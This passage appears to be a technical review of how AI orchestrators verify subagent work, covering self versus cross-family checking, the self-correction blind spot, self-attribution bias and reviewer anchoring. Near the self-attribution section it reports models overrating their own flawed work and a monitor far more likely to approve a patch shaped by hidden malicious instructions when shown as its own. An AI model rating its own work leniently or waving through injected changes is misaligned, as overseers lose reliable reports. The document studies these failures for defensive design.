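The cause may lie outside the models. On the seven datasets, the human raters had worked from each dataset's own instructions, while the judges read the researchers' versions of the criteria. Jev and the language models scored lower than the humans on six of the seven, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that the judges never saw. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with each other. A new model can't fix a gap in the instructions. If an orchestrator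 leaves a requirement out of the task description, the worker will miss it, and so will any checker that reads the same description, regardless of who trained it.

### Self-, same-family and cross-family verification

The largest direct comparison of checkers is by Lu and colleagues. They tested 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Their main analysis covers the 21 models that had received training beyond the basic prediction of text, from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1's smaller derivatives. Each model solved the problems and then judged answers from three sources:

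- itself (self-verification);
- models of other sizes in its family (same-family verification);
- models in other families (cross-family verification).

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, same-family verification slightly larger ones, and cross-family verification the largest. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate checkers overall, but they did not gain more from checking their own answers. Stronger solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

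The researchers converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical representations of their content and measured how similar these were for each pair of models. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. When the checker and solver came from different model families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose.

Some of the study's cross-family pairs share an ancestor, because its "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. This would tend to make the measured advantage of cross-family checking too small.

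### Why strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from self-verification. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. Such phrases appeared in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from self-verification. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, a copy checking its work will find few more.

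That is plausible, but four families are not many, and "wait" does not always introduce a real check. Some of the cross-family advantage must also have a simpler explanation, which is that the work being checked is different. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so verifier gain is small when it checks itself. Many of the solvers it checks in other families are weaker, and they make more errors, which are probably also more obvious.

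The comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training has the same difficulty. Training reduced the gain from self-verification and increased the gain from cross-family verification, but it also raised Qwen3's accuracy by 35.4%, leaving it fewer errors to catch. The catch rate in self-verification also fell, which is better evidence for shared errors because a catch rate does not depend directly on the number of errors. However, the errors that remain after reasoning training may be hard for any checker to spot.

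A fairer test gives different checkers the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this with questions about medical images, and estimates how much more likely a checker is to accept a wrong answer that it wrote itself. The estimate adjusts for how lenient each checker is in general and how convincing each model's errors are. Without those adjustments, a checker that accepts nearly everything can appear to share the worker's blind spots.

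### Differences between tasks

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, satisfiability problems and two sets of school-level and competition mathematics than on general knowledge, common sense, specialised science and matrix multiplication. This fits the distinction between tasks whose answers are quick to check and tasks the checker has to redo. Checking a matrix product, for example, generally means recalculating it.

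The Sudokus had only 12 empty cells and the satisfiability problems at most eight variables, so success on them says little about large instances.

The two groups matter more when the checker comes from another family. Self-verification produced little gain on any task, and the gain had no clear relation to how easy the task was to solve. Gains from same-family and cross-family checking were higher on tasks the models solved more often. For a strong reasoning model in this study, choosing an easily checked task was not enough to make a copy a useful checker.

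### When the other model is weaker

The models in these studies are much smaller than the best models of 2026, and a team that already uses the best model available must choose a weaker one if it wants a different model as the checker. In the study by Lu and colleagues, using a checker from another family helped more when the checker was itself a good solver, so a model from another family is not automatically a good choice.

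The table below uses the worker from the two-attempt example, which is right 86.5% of the time. A second model answers each item, and the orchestrator accepts the worker's answer only if the two agree. In this example, wrong answers to the same item always match.

| Who makes the second attempt | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the worker | 38% | 6% | 90.7% |
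| A different model, equally accurate, with independent errors | 86.5% | 13.5% | 97.6% |
| A weaker model, wrong 27% of the time, with independent errors | 73% | 27% | 94.5% |
| A weaker model, wrong 90% of the time on the worker's hard items and 20% on the rest | 33% | 21% | 88.4% |

The last two models have the same overall error rate of 27%. One is a better checker than a copy if the orchestrator can redo the many right answers that this model rejects. The other is worse than a copy in every column because it fails on the same hard items and adds mistakes of its own. A different model's value as a checker depends on how often it is right on the items that the worker gets wrong.

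Several findings suggest that the last row is more realistic. Strong models share errors across developers, and the same items may well be hard for weaker models too. In a set of learner essays, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on only 9.4% of the verdicts that the Decider got wrong, compared with 52.8% of those the Decider got right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judges without a reference answer agree with experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves.

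Kim and colleagues show that a judge that marks other models against its own answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the errors they share. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers that it didn't reach. A weaker checker that works this way would raise false alarms on the items that the worker got right and the checker got wrong. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, small judges also showed the strongest bias towards similar models.

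Weaker models can get some questions right that stronger ones get wrong. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. They then looked at the test questions that the small model got right but a large model trained on the true answers got wrong. When the large model was trained on the small model's labels instead, it answered 42% of these correctly, so it had learned something from the small model that the true answers had not taught it. The small models had 1–3 billion parameters and the large ones 7–9 billion, which is very small by current standards, and the experiment tested training, not checking. A weaker checker also has a better chance of succeeding when it can test an answer against explicit rules instead of producing its own.

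To find out whether a copy or a particular other model is the better checker, an engineer can have both check the same labelled sample of the worker's outputs, then compare their catch rates and false alarm rates. It also helps to count the errors that only one of them catches, because if each finds errors the other misses, using both could be better than choosing one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests whether this happens with a fresh-context copy and a reviewer from another model.

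If every other available model is too weak, the remaining option is to change what the copy does and sees. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways a checker with the worker's weights can still have an advantage. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, check one claim at a time, look up a source that the worker never opened, or follow a checklist that people compiled from past failures. Each of these gives the copy a reason to reach a different conclusion from the worker's.

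## Checking in the worker's own conversation or in a new one

The simplest way to change what a copy sees is to have it check the answer in a new conversation instead of the one that produced it. The weights and the answer stay the same, but models are often more critical in a new conversation. How much this helps depends on whether the model can recognise the error. The best-known experiment on the subject avoids that question by planting errors that the model can recognise.

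### How a model sees whose words are whose

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text. Markers show where each message starts and whether it is a standing instruction from the system, a message from the user, a result from a tool, or the model's own turn. Developers call this format a chat template.

The model has no separate record of what it wrote, so a program can insert words after the marker that opens the model's turn and let the model continue as if it had written them. This technique, called prefilling, lets researchers put exactly the same error in either the model's turn or the user's.

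When a model checks its work in the same conversation, the work is in the model's own turn, while in a new conversation it is normally in the user's. Moving an error between the two turns tests only the effect of that change, because a new conversation also leaves out everything else the worker saw and wrote, such as its failed attempts.

### Self-Correction Bench

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested models by planting errors either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. A model corrected the answer when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the same sentence appeared there.

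The benchmark has three sets of items:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer;
- 1,313 school mathematics problems with solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake;
- 448 harder mathematics problems with solutions containing mistakes that a language model really made.

The tested model responds to the error or continues from it, and a judge model decides whether it reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is the share of the model's accuracy that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

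$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the trivial questions when they appeared in the user's turn and 42.7% when they appeared in its own. Its blind spot on that set is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The blind spot is defined as zero if a model never recovers from errors in the user's turn, because the model hasn't shown that it can correct those errors at all.

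The main test covered 14 open models, all running without a reasoning mode. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy on each set, including a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Items | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
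| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models weren't asked to review anything, so the 64.5% doesn't measure the share of errors that a model misses when it reviews its own work. To correct an error in its own turn, a model had to interrupt itself unprompted, whereas it could correct an error in the user's turn as it started its reply. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of starting a new turn.

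### Why models let planted errors stand

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models therefore knew enough to correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. However, every item contains an error, so the test does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain polished answers, and in most of those Tsui examined, the median example had no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

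To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 5,306 examples of text from reasoning models. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. Recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics. Recovery from errors in the user's turn fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on school mathematics. The blind spot is measured relative to recovery from errors in the user's turn, so part of its reduction comes from this fall.

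Tsui also looked for the effect of role inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, averaged them separately for errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's turn, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the error being in the model's turn.

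Shifting the activations towards the "user" end made the models correct more errors, even though the errors were still in their own turn. On school mathematics, Llama's recovery rate rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The direction came from the school mathematics problems but also worked on other sets. This is good evidence that the way these two models represent role affects whether they correct an error. It is only part of the explanation, because the shift left Llama far below the 65.2% it reached with errors in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

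In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) added the missing request for a check. They planted a false claim in the model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In the comparison conditions, they gave the same instruction but put the identical claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. They used 30 items for each combination of model and subject, and in 10 of the 12 combinations, putting the claim in at least one of those other places significantly increased corrections.

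In mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It flagged 60% of the claims repeated in a user message and 87% of those repeated as stored memory, but only 3% of those repeated as a tool result. An orchestrator that receives its subagents' work through a tool call may therefore not get the full benefit of seeing that work outside its own reasoning. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o improved almost as much with a tool result as with a user message.

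These increases overstate the effect of role, because the comparison conditions also repeat the claim, which draws attention to it. When Chen and colleagues marked off the repeated claim without giving it a role, part of the improvement remained. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so more flagging did not mean more right answers. But a checker that is supposed to report errors has still failed if it corrects one without mentioning it.

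### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot arises because errors grow inside the model as it writes. They describe the model's internal state at step *t* as *h_t* and measure how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next:

$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

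The spectral radius ρ of *F_T* is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying *F_T* repeatedly makes every disturbance die out if ρ is below 1 and makes some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. According to the paper's main theorem, a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. According to a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

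This theory is best treated as a hypothesis, and its assumptions do not match the experiment it is meant to explain. The proof treats an error in the user's turn as a token in the text and an error in the model's turn as a disturbance of the internal state. In Self-Correction Bench, both errors are tokens in the text, with identical wording. The theory therefore assumes the difference it is meant to derive. It also has no term for the role markers, which are what the experiment varied.

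The equation for the internal state is also wrong for a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It sets each token's state to the previous token's state plus a correction. A transformer adds corrections from layer to layer within one token, and each new token starts from its own representation. The model can also use the wrong token directly when it processes later ones. The error would stay in the text even if the disturbance died out, and a growing disturbance would not necessarily be harder to notice.

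The threshold for "Wait" has a more basic problem. When ρ is 1 or more, (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would exceed it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range, but under their main theorem this is where the blind spot occurs. To reproduce Tsui's result, they use ρ = 0.95, where their theory implies there is no blind spot. In the proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

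Their measurements do not support the theory. They report a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention for four models, but their separate figures for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% figure is the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. The idea that errors compound during generation may still be worth testing, but Tsui's explanation, based on role and training data, has much better support.

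### Errors that the model made itself

Planted errors can show whether role matters, but they are a poor guide to how many of its own errors a model will catch. In the two-attempt example from the discussion of shared errors, a copy exposed only 38% of the worker's own errors, because it repeated most of them. If an experimenter had planted the errors on items chosen at random, the same copy would have exposed 86.5%.

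Tsui ran a smaller test on models' own errors, using three open models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mathematical and factual errors came from two existing benchmarks. When Tsui presented them in the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B had recovered from 89.5% of the planted errors in school mathematics, but from only 6.4% of its own errors on the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench.

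Part of that difference comes from harder problems. Without the two most difficult sources in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-7B's figure rises to 12.5%, though this is based on only 64 errors. Even so, these models failed to correct most of their own errors when shown them as somebody else's text.

The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero, and the formula gives 100% whenever the model corrects even one error in the user's turn. Tsui interprets the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. But the test never had a model recheck the error in its own turn, so some of the recoveries might have happened on any second attempt, whether the text was in the model's turn or the user's.

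The measure is also stricter than checking requires, because it counts a model as failing if it rejects a wrong answer but then gives another wrong one. A checker that did this would still have caught the error, so these models could catch more than 10.8% of errors.

### Ratings in the model's own conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to real review, in which someone asks a model to rate a piece of work. Self-attribution bias means that a model rates the same content more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and separately varied where the work appeared in the conversation and whether the rating model had produced it.

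They compared three formats:

- in a new context, the work stands in a user's message and the model rates it;
- in the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in one response;
- in the previous-turn format, the work stands in an earlier turn of the model's and the user then asks for a rating.

For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated them from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests determined which patches were correct. The researchers chose issues that an older, weaker model had failed to fix, so that the models would produce enough wrong patches to detect.

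They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated right patches from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right patch has a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order (ties count half) |
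|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

The model did worse in the own-conversation formats mainly because it raised its ratings of wrong patches more than its ratings of right ones. The previous-turn result also shows that starting a new turn in the same conversation does not remove the problem.

These figures come from a single comparison, not an average over the ten models, and the paper is inconsistent about which model they describe. In a caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's, but in the text the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4. Every model in the study showed the bias in at least one setting, but not in all of them.

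The bias was much stronger when the model had actually written the work. When a model rated another model's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch placed in the rater's own turn. A team that tests its checker on another author's work can therefore wrongly conclude that a model reviews its own work as well in the same conversation as in a new one.

One possible reason is that models can tell their own text from inserted text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained for conversation recognise their own output and react to it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this directly by asking eight models whether they wrote the earlier text in their turns. If models notice the difference, text inserted into a model's turn is an imperfect substitute for text the model wrote.

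Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a new context, labelled as the model's own, as another model's, or not at all. Each model's average rating typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. So an engineer who pastes work into a new conversation gains little by hiding who wrote it from this kind of rater, although labels may matter more for other kinds of judging.

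When Claude Sonnet 4 rated how harmful code was, a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias either. In the study's safety scenarios, models also underrated the risk of their own actions. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch shaped by malicious instructions hidden in the code if the patch was presented as its own work.

### Whether the two studies disagree

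Tsui's models recovered from at most about one in ten of their own errors when the errors appeared as outside text. The model in the code test told its own correct patches from its wrong ones almost perfectly in a new context. The two tests differ in nearly every respect, so these results need not conflict.

| | Tsui, own errors | Khullar and colleagues, code correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics and factual questions | Patches for software issues |
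| Models | Three small open models from 2024 | GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025 |
| Work shown | Only wrong answers that the model had left uncorrected | Right and wrong patches, on issues that a weaker model had failed to fix |
| What the model had to do | Reach the right answer | Give a rating |
| Measure | Share of errors followed by a right answer | AUROC |
| Result outside the model's own turn | 4.3–10.8% | 0.99 |

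The measures alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a model gives every wrong patch a 6 and every right patch an 8. Its AUROC is 1, but an orchestrator that accepts anything rated 5 or more catches no errors. The model might also be unable to repair any of the wrong patches. A high AUROC means a good threshold exists, but the orchestrator still has to find it. A threshold chosen from ratings in a new context may be too low for the worker's conversation, where ratings are inflated.

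The models and tasks also matter. A small model that fails a hard mathematics problem may be unable to recognise the right answer, whatever role the text is given, while a much stronger model may be able to tell that a patch doesn't address the issue. Neither study ran the other's test on its own models, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the models' ability and how much from the choice of errors and measures.

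The studies appear to disagree on two other points. Tsui found a large effect with text that the model had not written, but Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared with such text. Reasoning also nearly removed the blind spot Tsui found but did not reliably reduce the bias in ratings. The studies probably measured two different failures. Tsui tested whether a model interrupts itself unprompted, a habit that reasoning models learn in training. The rating task already asks for a judgement, so the remaining failure is leniency towards the model's own work. The results of Chen and colleagues do not fit this division neatly, because their models often failed to flag planted claims even when told to audit them. However, their measure required the model to name one particular false step.

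A new conversation is the better default when an orchestrator needs a grade. Asking a follow-up question in the worker's conversation is simpler and can take less computation, because the system can reuse earlier work, but the code test suggests that it makes wrong work harder to distinguish from right work. The size of the benefit is uncertain. *When Does a Second Model Help?* planted errors in code and documents and scored reviews on a measure combining errors found with false reports. Reviews in new conversations scored 28.6% and those in the same conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

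Neither main study reports how often a current model catches its own errors in a new conversation. A new conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and it still contains the worker's answer, which can mislead the checker. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compared reasoning models' scores when they solved problems directly and when their context contained errors, the latter under what it calls an external error signal. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 66.2 to 25.0, while Nemotron-32B's fell only from 83.8 to 76.9.

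## What to show a reviewer in a new session, and whether to repeat the review

An orchestrator that opens a new session for a review can show the reviewer the output alone, or add the original request, the worker's reasoning or an earlier review. Each addition can expose errors the reviewer could not otherwise see, but it can also anchor the reviewer by pulling its judgement towards a conclusion already reached.

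Suppose a subagent has to write a function that lists customers by date of last purchase and leaves out closed accounts. Its function sorts correctly but includes the closed accounts.

| Added to the output | What the reviewer could notice | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A sorting bug, but not the closed accounts | The reviewer has to guess the purpose and may object to things the user wanted |
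| The original request | That closed accounts should not be there | The reviewer may tick off the listed requirements and overlook other faults |
| The worker's reasoning | That the worker assumed an earlier step had removed closed accounts | A fluent justification may make the assumption seem safe |
| An earlier review | Which parts someone has already examined | The reviewer may simply agree with it |

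*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which the critic works in a new context. The critic receives the hypothesis, the plan, the experimental results and the evaluation criteria, so it can still notice a missed requirement, but it does not see the reasoning of the agent that did the work.

### Hiding the draft as well

A reviewer can also work without seeing the output. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of this, tried with the now long-obsolete Llama 65B. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft's facts, answered those questions, and revised the draft. For example, if the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, a checking question would be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

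The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered the questions. The first two columns of results give the share of listed names that were right, and the last gives a score from an automatic fact-checker.

| Method | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Answers written with the draft in view | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
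| Answers written in a separate prompt, draft hidden | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Each question in its own prompt, draft hidden | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, but checking with the draft in view had already produced most of the improvement on the birthplace lists, and the largest gain on biographies came from explicitly comparing each answer with the draft. On the birthplace lists, the separate prompt cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

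The method works when a model can answer narrow questions more accurately than it can write a long list. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions, which repeat the doubtful claim.

If the model has learned something false, however, its answer to the checking question may repeat the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection and combines the method with a search of outside documents.

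### Four ways to review the same work

The most direct comparison of what to show a reviewer is *Cross-Context Review* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026; not the Song who worked on *Mind the Gap*). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each: a false fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to its intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. One program, for example, counted Saturdays as business days.

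The same model reviewed each piece in four ways, three times each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the review found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a review reports four problems and two match planted errors, its precision is 50%. With five planted errors, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. A review that reports every conceivable problem has high recall but low precision, so its F1 is low. The table averages each score over individual reviews, so the F1 column differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

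| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, output only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| New session, output and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Same session, second pass | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Even among errors that Song classed as critical, the output-only reviews found just 40%.

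The first version of the paper claimed that the output-only review beat all the others in every run. Song later checked the records and withdrew most of this claim. The significance tests had used only the first run, the only one in which the output-only review came first. In the third run of same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output, and excluded the run. That run had scored only 19.4%, so including it had made the new session look better by comparison.

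After the correction, only the advantage over the second pass was statistically significant across runs. Even that result is hard to interpret because, according to the experiment's script, the second prompt asked the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. Second passes reported about as many problems as single reviews (5.5 against 5.6), so the score seems to cover only the second list. If so, an error that the model found the first time and didn't repeat would count as missed, which would lower the score whether the session was new or not.

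Other features of the experiment could shift the results in either direction:

- A program matched findings to planted errors by location and by Korean keywords, so it may have given too little credit to reviews in English, which were more common in new sessions.
- A reviewer that found a real defect Song had not planted got a false positive for it.
- The errors went in after the worker had finished, so the same-session reviewer was not judging its own mistakes. Since Khullar and colleagues found much more leniency towards work that the model had really written, the test may understate the benefit of a new session.

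Song's work has a single author, has had no peer review, and covers one worker model. No independent replication with 2026 models seems to exist. The nearest check is Kwon's *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which used real defects that a human quality engineer had listed in five files from AI agent projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the files with either a detailed protocol or a short instruction. When both reviews ran in one session, the protocol fully caught two of eight defects and the short instruction caught none. In independent sessions with blind scoring, the protocol scored 6 out of a possible 24 and the short instruction scored 5. Kwon did not compare a new session with the worker's own, but the catch rates are as low as Song's. The difference between the two prompts almost disappeared in independent sessions, which is also a reason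 to give each review prompt its own session when comparing them.

### Whether to include the request

In Song's experiment, reviewers who saw the request scored almost five points lower than those who didn't, possibly because the request anchored them to what the worker was trying to do. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But none of the five error types was defined as a departure from the request, so the test could detect harm from including it much more easily than benefit.

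*When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's extension of the experiment from October 2026, repeated the comparison with models from other companies as reviewers. Withholding the request changed F1 from 32.3% to 32.1% for GPT-5.4, from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 24.0% to 27.0% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

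This is weak evidence of harm, while seeing the request is certain to help the reviewer whenever the worker may have skipped a requirement. Showing the request is therefore a sensible default. An orchestrator that can run two reviews could include the request in only one.

### Showing an earlier verdict

There is better evidence that an earlier verdict affects a reviewer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable. The C and C++ part of the test had 435 vulnerable pieces and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers kept the code fixed and changed one sentence, which said that an automated security analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

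Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable code with the "VULNERABLE" label than with the "SAFE" label, but it also flagged 32 points more of the harmless code. The label is of little use to an orchestrator because it made the model flag more code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

GPT 5.2 did the opposite, flagging about 9 points less of the vulnerable code and 11 points less of the harmless code when the code was labelled "VULNERABLE". So an engineer can't correct for anchoring by assuming that every model leans towards the earlier verdict. A milder statement, that the code had or had not passed checks before merging, had a smaller effect on both models.

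*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot that passed a full review to the next instance. One instance of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed three of the 30 pieces, a second judged each of its findings, and a third made the final decision. The second and third instances accepted all 15 findings, though the F1 of 32.9% implies that only about five matched planted errors. Song attributes the agreement to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what they are told. That may be right, but some of the other ten findings could be real defects that nobody planted, and the pilot never had the second instance judge the findings without the first one's reasoning.

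### Reviewing a second time

A second review in another new session starts without the earlier verdict, but it adds false reports as well as finding more real errors. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested this on the same 30 pieces, again with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the second reviewer saw only the output. In another, it also saw the first reviewer's questions and the answers from another instance that had not seen the worker's conversation. The figures are averages per piece, and each piece had five planted errors.

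| Reviews | Findings | Planted errors found | False findings | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two, the second with the output only | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |

These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier experiment. Song attributes the higher score for a single review to a new matching program, but the reviews also reported about twice as many findings (9.3, up from 4.5), which a matching program can't cause.

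The separate second review raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0%. It found another 0.43 planted errors per piece but added 4.47 false findings, so about one new finding in eleven was useful. Song concludes that one review is best and suggests that reviewers under pressure to find something new invent problems. That can't explain the result for the output-only reviewer, which did not know about the first review. A simpler explanation is that two lists contain more false findings than one.

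The scoring also counts duplicates as mistakes, although an orchestrator could merge them. Excluding duplicates, the average counts give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two, which is only about half the original gap. Whether a second review is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false report, which F1 does not measure. A team checking code that handles payments may accept ten false reports to find one more real fault.

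Showing the second reviewer the questions and answers produced fewer false findings than a separate review, but it also distracted the reviewer. In one early trial, three of the reviewer's four new findings criticised the answers instead of the work. Song then told reviewers to use the answers just for reference, but this reduced false findings only slightly.

The best F1 score, 39.3%, came from running three separate reviews and counting only findings that at least two of them reported. A single review scored only slightly lower, at 37.6%, for a third of the cost.

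### Giving the second review to another model

Two copies of a model tend to miss the same errors, so a second review may find more if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested this on the original 150 planted errors, showing every reviewer only the output. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant.

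But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in that run. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so the fairer comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which was not a significant difference. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

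The 56.7% is also the highest result from the available runs, in which mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4 ran inside a programming tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files, but it could still have had access to them.

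The two models missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with those success rates would have found about 96. The models did seem to have different strengths. Claude's output-only reviews had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%, but scored 24.5% on the tutorials, where reviewers from other companies scored between 30.1% and 42.1%. These differences are untested, and each category has only ten pieces.

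Song also looked for the same effect in published data from early 2024, in which models judged whether answers contained errors. There, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of errors found by 0.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The models and the task were too different for this to confirm or contradict the main result.

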